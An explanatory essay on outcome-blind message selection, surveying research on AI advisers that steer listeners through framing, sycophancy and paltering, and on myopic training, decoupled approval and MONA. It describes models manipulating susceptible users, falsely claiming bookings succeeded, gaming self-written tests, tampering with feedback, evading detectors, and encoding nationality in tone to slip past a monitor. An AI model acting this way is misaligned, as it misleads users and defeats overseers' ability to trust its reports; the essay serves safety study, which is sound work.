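# Outcome-blind message selection: AI advisers that do not choose their words by the listener's predicted reaction

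## What it means to choose a message without regard to its effect

Outcome-blind message selection is a proposed restriction on AI systems that give advice. Such a system, the adviser, answers a question with one of many possible replies, and a person, the listener, reads the reply and decides what to do. Under the restriction, the adviser may use what it knows about the subject, but it may not choose its words based on the listener response, which is whatever the listener comes to believe, want or decide because of the message. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the worry is that a system able to predict people's reactions could direct their decisions without lying.

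### How true statements steer

Most questions have many true and relevant answers. A surgeon can tell a patient the probability of surviving an operation or of dying from it. Either figure can be calculated from the other, but people choose differently depending on which one they are given. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports an experiment in which 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying, so medical training did not remove the effect.

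*The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) had already described such shifts of preference as predictable. An adviser that can predict which decision each wording will produce can pick the decision first and then choose the wording that leads to it. This is steering, which means choosing a message because of the decision the adviser expects it to produce.

There is no obvious neutral wording to fall back on, either, and giving both figures does not reliably cancel the effect. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw survival and mortality figures together leaned more towards surgery than those who saw mortality alone, as did those who saw survival alone. Defenders of "libertarian paternalism", the policy of nudging people towards choices that they would themselves endorse, conclude that somebody always has to pick a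 frame. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes one premise of their argument, that a rational person must react identically to logically equivalent descriptions. The objection may well be right, since a patient might sensibly take a doctor's choice of words as a hint, but it matters little here because an adviser that foresees the shift can exploit it whether or not the shift is a mistake.

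Language models already slant true material when given a reason to. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 scenarios. One instruction was to write a plain decision-support summary. The other gave the model an institutional role and an objective, such as raising enrolment, without specifying how to pursue it. The models hardly ever dropped adverse facts. On a scale where losing one adverse fact counts as 0.33, no model's average shift exceeded about 0.03. Instead, they moved favourable facts forward and softened or brightened the language, for example by describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". On a framing scale from −1 to 1, every model moved towards its objective by between 0.15 and 0.30. No listener made a decision in this experiment, so it shows that the models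 slanted the text but doesn't measure how much the slant influences readers.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured changes in people's beliefs after GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model was allowed to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When it was instructed to use accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points. Part of that reduction came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. The remaining rise was not due to true statements alone, since 5.9 per cent of the checkable claims were still false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Misleading people with true statements is usually called paltering. A rule of truthfulness therefore seems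 well worth having, but it leaves a good part of the problem unsolved.

### Why this bears on oversight

Steering matters most when the listener is one of the people responsible for the AI system. They keep the system correctable by reading its reports on its own work and deciding whether to leave it running, retrain it or switch it off. A system could defeat this oversight by disabling the off switch, or by choosing to file only the true reports that leave nobody wanting to use the switch. The second method gives an auditor no false statement to find. Costello and colleagues warn that paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, may get past human fact-checkers and automated deception monitors for this reason.

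In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. They found that AI systems shifted attitudes 6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and that an AI increased charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. Five to ten months later, the AI effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

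A rule against manipulation is hard to write because good advice changes minds too, and nobody has a definition that cleanly separates the two. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper finds all four hard to define precisely. Harm, for instance, needs a baseline, and the obvious baseline (the person as they were before) counts all learning as damage. Outcome-blindness avoids the questions of covertness and harm because it concerns only how the adviser came to pick the message, which a developer can hope to control. However, it also rules out advisers whose influence everybody would welcome.

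### A patient and four summaries

In an example with invented numbers, patients have to choose between surgery and waiting. The right choice for a patient is the one they would make with full understanding, and decision quality is the share of patients who make it. Half of the patients are number-readers, who take in a table easily, and half are word-readers, who do better with sentences. In each group, surgery is right for half of the patients and waiting is right for the other half.

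A message is admissible if it meets fixed standards such as truth, relevance and completeness, applied without regard to the message's effect. The adviser has four admissible messages. One is a table of outcomes, one describes the outcomes in plain prose, one gives them as chances of survival, and one gives them as chances of death.

| Summary | Number-readers choosing surgery | Word-readers choosing surgery | Number-readers choosing rightly | Word-readers choosing rightly |
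|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 50% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Plain prose | 50% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Survival-framed | 60% | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Death-framed | 40% | 20% | 75% | 65% |

Real patients differ in how they use what they read, though they do not divide this neatly. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, lists a study that grouped people by whether they based their decisions mainly on the supplied data or on personal experience. Those who used the data chose surgery over radiation more often when the framing was positive than when it was negative.

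In the first case, the adviser's goal is to help patients choose rightly. It predicts the values in the last two columns, then gives number-readers the table and word-readers the prose. As a result, 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other choose rightly, or 87.5 per cent overall. Half of all patients have surgery, which matches the share who should.

Suppose a clinic earns its money from operations and has built an adviser to bring in more of them. The survival frame gives the highest surgery rate in both groups, 60 and 80 per cent, so the adviser uses it with every patient. The overall surgery rate rises to 70 per cent, while decision quality falls to 70 per cent, the average of 75 and 65.

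The clinic's adviser harms only the patients who should wait. Let *a* be the share choosing surgery among patients who need it, and *b* the share choosing surgery among patients who should wait. The surgery rate is (*a* + *b*)/2 and decision quality is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. Both are 0.70 for the clinic's adviser, so *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.50. For the helpful adviser, *a* = 0.875 and *b* = 0.125. Half of the patients who should wait therefore choose surgery with the clinic's adviser, compared with one in eight with the helpful adviser, while patients who need surgery do slightly better. An auditor who followed up only the patients who needed surgery would prefer the clinic's adviser, and reading the messages would not reveal the problem, because every one of them is true.

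The helpful adviser tailors its message to each listener. The clinic's adviser sends everyone the same text, so an adviser can steer people without tailoring. Both systems forecast what patients will do after each summary and send the summary with the best forecast. They differ only in how they measure "best." Outcome-blindness prohibits this procedure, so it prohibits both systems.

### The condition

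The definition can be exact. Write *x* for the question together with the facts of the case. Write *r* for a forecast, which assigns a predicted listener response to each message the adviser might send. Let π(*m* | *x*, *r*) be the probability that the adviser sends message *m*. The adviser is outcome-blind if

π(*m* | *x*, *r*) = π(*m* | *x*, *r*′)

for every message *m*, every case *x* and every pair of forecasts *r* and *r*′. In words: given the question and the facts of the case, the message is independent of the predicted response.

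A message is "independent" of the listener's predicted reaction, in the sense meant here, if the adviser would send the same message under different forecasts. Logs alone can't establish this. The clinic's adviser sends the survival frame to everyone, so its logs show no correlation between message and predicted reaction. But it is not outcome-blind, because it would switch to the death frame if the forecasts were swapped, with 70 per cent surgery predicted under the death frame and 30 per cent under the survival frame. An outcome-blind adviser would keep sending the same message. Checking for independence therefore takes an experiment or a look at how the system works inside. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test for intent, which is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts so as to keep its influence over a person.

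The definition depends heavily on the distinction between facts of the case and predicted reactions. The patient's age, the size of the tumour and the question the patient asked all belong to *x* and should shape the message. A forecast that the word "mortality" will frighten this patient belongs to *r*. How the adviser uses a piece of information matters more than its subject. A weak heart makes an operation more dangerous, and the adviser should say so. If the same weak heart also suggests that the patient is anxious and that a gentler frame would persuade them to have surgery, the adviser may not choose its words on that basis.

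Some facts about the listener are hard to classify. Being a word-reader doesn't change the patient's illness and matters to the message only because it affects how the patient will take it. On a strict reading, it therefore counts as a predicted reaction, and the helpful adviser loses its 87.5 per cent. This looks uncomfortable, since anyone who explains difficult things has to care about being understood. But if the patient writes "no tables, please", the preference has become part of the question and the adviser can honour it.

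### Three places to impose it

To keep an adviser from choosing messages by their predicted effect, a developer can try changing its training objective, its rule for selecting messages, or what it knows about the listener.

The training objective is the score that the adviser is trained to raise. An overseer, either a person or another system, scores the adviser's messages. If the score depends on what listeners do next, training favours wording that gets them to do whatever raises it. Carroll and colleagues use the term "instrumental control incentive" for a causal path that runs from a system's action, through some variable, to its reward. For the clinic's adviser, the path runs from the summary, through the patient's choice, to the fee. A developer can remove such an incentive, for example by penalising influence, or hide it by training the system on a deliberately false causal model in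 which its outputs don't affect parts of the person's state. Hiding the incentive leaves the real path in place, so the protection presumably lasts only as long as the false model does. Even an objective without this incentive doesn't guarantee that the adviser won't manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models trained on internet text can pick up manipulative habits from the people who wrote it, even when nothing rewards manipulation.

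A selection rule applies later, once there are candidate messages to choose from. The developer fixes a procedure that doesn't use any forecast of the listener's reaction, such as a standing order of preference among formats or a random draw from the admissible messages. Even if the adviser knew exactly how the patient would react to each summary, that knowledge could not affect the choice. But the rule doesn't control how the candidates are written, so if a model trained on patients' reactions drafted all four summaries, they would already be slanted before the rule was applied.

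A developer can make the listener's reaction harder to predict by withholding the listener's history, habits and earlier conversations from the adviser. The adviser then cannot tell whether the listener responds more to numbers or to wording. But it still has general knowledge of people. A system that has read the research on framing can predict, without seeing a patient's file, that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described in terms of survival.

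## Training the adviser only on its immediate score

Some steering takes more than one message. An adviser built to sell operations could use its first reply to make a patient nervous about waiting and bring up surgery only in the second. The nervousness doesn't raise the adviser's score until the second turn, so training reinforces the first reply only if the training objective counts later turns. Myopic training leaves those turns out and rewards each output only for its own immediate score.

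### Setting the discount to zero

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward and acts again. Training adjusts the system to raise the expected value of

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

Here *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is zero, every term after the first disappears, so training compares the replies available at each step only by the reward at that step.

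Suppose, again with invented numbers, that patients rate each reply between 0 and 1. A plain first reply gets 0.7 and the next reply gets 0.5. An alarming first reply gets 0.6 because it is unpleasant to read, but the frightened patient is grateful when the next reply offers an operation and rates it 0.9. With a discount factor of γ, the plain opening totals 0.7 + 0.5γ and the alarming one totals 0.6 + 0.9γ, so the alarming opening scores higher whenever γ is above 0.25. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 1.15 and 1.41. At γ = 0, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so training favours the plain opening.

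A developer can get the same effect by cutting conversations into single replies and scoring each one in isolation. This removes the reward for alarming the patient but doesn't forbid the adviser from doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a behaviour can still occur by accident when nothing rewards it. They often prefer removing the reward to banning the behaviour outright, because a system with no reason to change people's preferences also has no reason to keep them from changing, and good arguments can still change people's minds.

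One-step training doesn't guarantee one-step reasoning either. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, describes a button that gives a system +1 now and −10 in the next episode. A myopic system that maximises reward ought to press it. But a system that expects its past self to have reasoned exactly as it does might not, because if it presses, its past self presumably pressed too, and the total is −9. This is speculative, but it shows how a system that cares only about the present could still act as if it were investing in the future. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the AI Alignment Forum about question-answering systems, think that many training procedures plausibly produce myopic systems by default, but they know of no way to make that outcome more likely.

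### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would raise a system's score but the system learns as if it would not. One-step training hides the incentive to prepare the listener, but the incentive still exists, and another part of the training process may respond to it.

Their simplest demonstration with rewards is a game that a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now and subtracts a full point from the next step. A system trained with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate reward, but large populations often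 ended up cooperating, giving up reward now for more later.

The copying explains much of this. A learner that happens to cooperate collects better rewards on later steps, so it tends to rank near the top when the outer loop compares scores. There also seems to be a subtler mechanism, because cooperation appeared even when the outer loop copied after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation and good scores occur together in the data. This correlation can mislead a learner even when there is no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled mostly on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

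The researchers also simulated a news recommender, which is closer to an adviser, with ten types of user and ten article topics. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender put one topic at the top, and the user clicked on something. The recommender was trained only to predict that click. Afterwards, the user's interest in the promoted topic rose, and users of that type became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the topic. A recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by learning what people wanted, or by changing their interests and driving away those who were hard to predict.

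With 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose faster and went higher. The mix of users and their interests also shifted faster, and the interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically dominated the audience. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment is no evidence about how much real recommenders change people. It does show that selecting the best performers can increase such drift even though every performer trains on one step at a time. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, copying actually reduced it, which suggests that a weak system can pass a test for this problem because it is weak. (Other researchers later used this simulation to test path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects along permitted causal paths only.)

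The researchers tried to remedy this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one group of users moves on before it can benefit, and a competitor benefits instead. In the simple game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in some runs with small populations and frequent copying. In the recommender simulation, it did not noticeably slow the drift, probably because the copies become different from one another, so a recommender suited to one audience is wrong for the next. Real groups of listeners presumably differ at least as much.

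### Keeping the versions that users like

If a company trains a chatbot one reply at a time, then tries several versions on its users and keeps the favourite, it is also running an outer loop. Users' ratings and return visits reflect a version's cumulative effect on them over days of use. A version whose replies make people more dependent on it can therefore win the comparison, even if training never rewarded a reply for doing so.

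In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed what they already believed or felt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it liked it. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post quoting the New York Times, adds that the winning version stood out in tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. A zero discount is supposed to exclude delayed effects such as these return visits.

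*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a more systematic filter. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate of Love reactions correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual rate. The researchers propose using the prediction to block releases that would lower users' satisfaction, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

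A company's choice between versions only loosely resembles the simulation. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent copying made the hidden incentive more likely to surface, but a company compares a handful of versions a few times a year, so its selection should be much weaker. But the versions are far more capable than a small simulated recommender, and the staff who choose between them may change the next round of training to produce versions more like the winner.

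### Steering inside a single message

Hiding all future rewards from the clinic's adviser doesn't change which message it chooses. The summary, the patient's choice and the fee all occur in one step, so the survival frame gets the highest score at γ = 0, as it does at γ = 0.9. Myopic training therefore doesn't make an adviser outcome-blind if the immediate score depends on the listener's reaction.

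In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the general argument with a model in which the person's way of judging can change. They write θₜ for the person's state of mind at step *t*, including beliefs, preferences and emotions, and *R*_θₜ for the reward as judged in that state. A myopic system maximises the expected value of *R*_θₜ at each step without regard to later steps. In their counterexample, a misleading clickbait headline gets more engagement than an honest one today but makes the user trust the service less tomorrow. A myopic system would choose the clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid.

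The timing of the person's judgement also matters. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values this change at −100 before it happens and at +100 afterwards. If the system's score uses Bob's judgement at each step, influencing him is the best choice only at horizons longer than two steps. But if Bob gives his rating afterwards, influencing him is already the best choice at a horizon of one. People press a thumbs-up button after reading the reply, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers, to both this retrospective scoring and the myopic objective. Such training can therefore reward persuasion even with a horizon of one step.

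*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns under these conditions. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users in conversations of at most two turns and rated each one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

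| Setting | Turns | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks |

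In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward such encouragement. When only 2 per cent would, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions of these susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. The model was tailoring its messages to steer users, in conversations of a single turn. This was also hard to detect, because the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

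Filtering the training data only partly helped. When another model removed the harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began discouraging users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Mixing in standard safety data was not very effective, even when it made up three quarters of the training set.

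All of these users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the setting with risky acts is unrealistic. The experiment shows what behaviour training can produce when feedback is exploitable, but not how common such feedback is. It also does not compare short and long horizons well. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, but training was too unstable for this to be evidence that longer horizons are safe.

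### Evidence from real users

Han and colleagues did train on predicted reactions from real people. They gave the predicted "Love" score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. The model's tone became more bubbly, but its measured helpfulness and safety declined, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart when they close a conversation.

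Each reply was scored on one predicted reaction, so the objective was myopic in form. But Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with users still being active a week or more later. An immediate score that predicts retention can reward some of the same behaviour as retention itself, so a developer who sets the discount factor to zero still has to ask why they chose that score.

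Some evidence suggests that people reward replies that leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of real conversations that a classifier had flagged for moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk of weakening a person's judgement or control over their life. Every category of flagged conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments on personal conflicts in which people exposed to sycophantic AI felt more in the right, were less inclined to apologise and were more likely to say they would use the system again.

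A developer doesn't need to retrain the model to exploit such ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method called best-of-*N*, in which a system drafts *N* replies and sends the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Raising *N* selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model was trained on listeners' approval, the system is steering the listener even though it optimises only the current message.

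User reactions are probably not the main source of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at different stages of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy was already at least 92 per cent as high as it was after the later preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

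These results don't rule out training on live user reactions as a cause of flattery, because the preference stage in these models used prepared pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI's account doesn't settle the question either. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update and thinks this probably amplified the shift, but it changed several other things at the same time. Yang and colleagues do show that most of the flattery in these models was there before any preference training, and a zero discount doesn't remove habits learned by imitation.

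### Why not lengthen the horizon?

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is nearly the opposite of the lesson a developer who favors myopic training would draw. The clickbait example supports OpenAI's view. Flattery that users come to regret would lose its advantage if the score included that regret, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

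But a longer horizon also gives slow influence time to work and increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases where one action can permanently switch a person from one way of judging to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always make the switch. Regret doesn't prevent this, because the switch has changed the person who gives the later ratings. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and that the better choice depends on the domain.

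The short horizon still seems safer for an adviser, provided that the score doesn't come from the listener. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't look for one person's weak spots. MONA, a training method that keeps the one-step horizon, scores an action by an overseer's judgement of where it is likely to lead, without waiting for the outcome.

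## Having someone other than the listener approve the message

When an overseer scores the message instead of the listener, the listener's reaction is no longer part of the training objective, but approval is also a human reaction to a message. Whoever approves a summary has read it, formed an impression and turned that impression into a number, so training an adviser to raise the number trains it to produce the impression. If the patient gives the approval, the adviser learns to steer the patient, because approval is one of the patient's reactions to the message. The overseer therefore has to be someone other than the listener, or at least someone whom the message under review has not already influenced.

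A clinic can meet the first condition by hiring a reviewer who never becomes a patient, but a summary's charm may still sway the reviewer. Decoupled approval is a training method designed to keep an output from influencing its own score.

### Acting on one output and scoring another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training on the answers can reward the assistant for turning the user into someone who gives high ratings. The paper defines this as tampering, or corrupting the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task.

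One safeguard is for the assistant to describe each action to a supervisor before taking it. The supervisor scores the description first, so the consequences of the action come too late to affect its score. But this keeps a person waiting at every step. Decoupled approval offers similar protection without the wait. Write π(*k* | *s*) for the probability that the system produces output *k* in situation *s*, and θ for the parameters that training adjusts. One training step goes as follows:

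1. The system draws an output *a* and, independently, another output *k* from the same probabilities.
2. It carries out *a*.
3. The overseer says how much they approve of *k*. The training process receives a score *d*, which the effects of *a* may have corrupted.
4. The training process updates the parameters:

θ ← θ + α *d* ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Here α sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) points in the direction that makes *k* more likely. A high score therefore makes *k* more likely next time, while *a* gets no credit. The method is myopic because the overseer is already supposed to account for long-term consequences when giving approval.

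To see why an output can't corrupt its own score, write δ(*s*, *k*) for the overseer's honest approval of *k*, and suppose that the effects of *a* add some amount *c* to whatever score comes next. The system receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, so the average update, apart from the factor α, is

E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

The second term splits into a product because *c* depends on *a*, and the system drew *a* and *k* independently. The last factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The corruption therefore cancels on average, and the expected update is the same as under honest approval.

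Suppose a system has two equally likely outputs. One is a useful reply, which the overseer would honestly score 1. The other presses a button that adds 10 to the next score, and the overseer would honestly score it 0. In ordinary training, the reply scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10. Under decoupled approval, the system presses the button half the time regardless of which output the overseer is scoring, so both average scores rise by 5. The reply then averages 6 and the button press averages 5, so the reply still scores higher.

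### Why persuasion is a harder case

This result depends on the corruption adding the same amount to every output the overseer might score. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise their own scores.

Persuasion probably works this way. A patient who has read a survival-framed summary becomes more favourable to surgery, and so to summaries that make surgery look good, but not to everything. Suppose patients would normally rate plain prose 0.7 and the survival frame 0.6, but reading a survival-framed summary makes them rate such summaries 0.3 higher. If patients rate the summary they have just read, the survival frame scores 0.9 and plain prose 0.7. With decoupling, the probability that a patient asked to rate the survival frame has already read a survival-framed summary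 is *p*, the share of the time that the adviser sends one. The survival frame's average score is then 0.6 + 0.3*p*, which exceeds 0.7 once *p* is above one third.

In this example, decoupling suppresses a persuasive message if the adviser rarely sends it, but reinforces it if the adviser already sends it often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the analysis to future work. If a language model has picked up persuasive habits from human writing, its persuasive messages may not be rare when training starts.

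Decoupling the outputs by drawing them separately protects the score from what a message does in the world, but not from what it does to the overseer reading it. An overseer can safely score a description of throwing a block, because the description doesn't move the block. But a description complete enough to judge a message by is the message itself, so an overseer who reads *k* to score it is exposed to whatever *k* does to its readers.

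### The experiments with decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where a system collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the system stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

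| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the blocks cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

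Replacing rewards with one-step approval accounted for much of the improvement. Adding decoupling then cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients, the kind of update given above. The remaining 6 per cent matches the rate for a system that had nothing to gain from tampering.

Without decoupling, systems trained on approval collected apples until they came across a block, threw it to raise their score, and went back to collecting apples. They tampered when they had the opportunity but didn't go looking for one. This limits tampering in a room where the blocks may be out of the way, but it limits an adviser less because every message is an opportunity to influence the reader.

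The tampering detector worked well as a penalty for a system trained on true rewards, but a system that could gain from tampering learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. A developer who penalises manipulative messages with a classifier runs the same risk. The simulated booking assistant described earlier similarly switched from false claims to discouragement after filtering.

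These results come from two training runs per method, with no people and no language. The overseer was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was accurate and the system could not sway it. The experiment tested whether independent draws protect a score from interference, and they mostly did. It provides little evidence about an overseer that can be fooled. Uesato and colleagues also warn that an overseer may find it harder to judge outputs that nobody acts on, because they have to imagine what would have followed. But leaving outputs unused helps with outcome-blindness, because the overseer has no patient's reaction to look at.

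### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval for a different purpose, which is to let a system learn useful plans without rewarding it for the results of those plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step *i*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, π(*s*ᵢ)) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, π(*s*ᵢ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the current state, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected rewards from all later steps instead of *r*ᴬ.

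An adviser might open by asking about a patient's other illnesses. The question tells the patient nothing, so it would earn little reward if scored only on its immediate benefit. With MONA, an overseer who sees why the answer will be useful can reward the question straight away. The alarming opening described earlier gets no reward for the patient's reply, and scores well only if the overseer thinks frightening the patient is a good way to begin.

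The overseer can put a lot of effort into this estimate, even commissioning a research project, but must not use the outcome of the system's action, so the feedback has to be given before that outcome is known.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. They trace the causal paths from an action to the score being maximised. In MONA, none of these paths runs through a later step, so the system has no incentive to control a patient's later decision. The score does include the approval, and the researchers point out that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

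The MONA paper says that MONA doesn't prevent "single-step reward hacking", in which an undesired action earns a high score in one step, and gives sycophancy as an example. So whether MONA rewards steering the listener within a single message depends on how the overseer gives approval.

### MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In each of the two language-model settings, both methods used the same scores at each step and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

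In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was scored mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned a lower measured score but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, which made the starting point artificial.

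The loan setting is closer to advice. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

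The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, the summary of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning about "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities across the data greatly reduced the ordinary model's performance but made little difference to the MONA model, which scored about 0.4. These results held over five runs of each method.

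The model slanted its summaries without being told to, because a favourable decision in the second step rewarded the wording in the first. MONA removed that link. The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was unlikely to mention nationality from the start.

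The remaining setting was a small grid in which a system earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the system can block the camera with one box and then push both in. With accurate approval, the system behaved as intended under one-step optimisation but blocked the camera under longer horizons. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a range of horizons still gave good performance without cheating. They also started one system with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA removed the habit. This is encouraging for advisers that already have manipulative habits, but the method works only if the overseer scores the habit below the alternatives.

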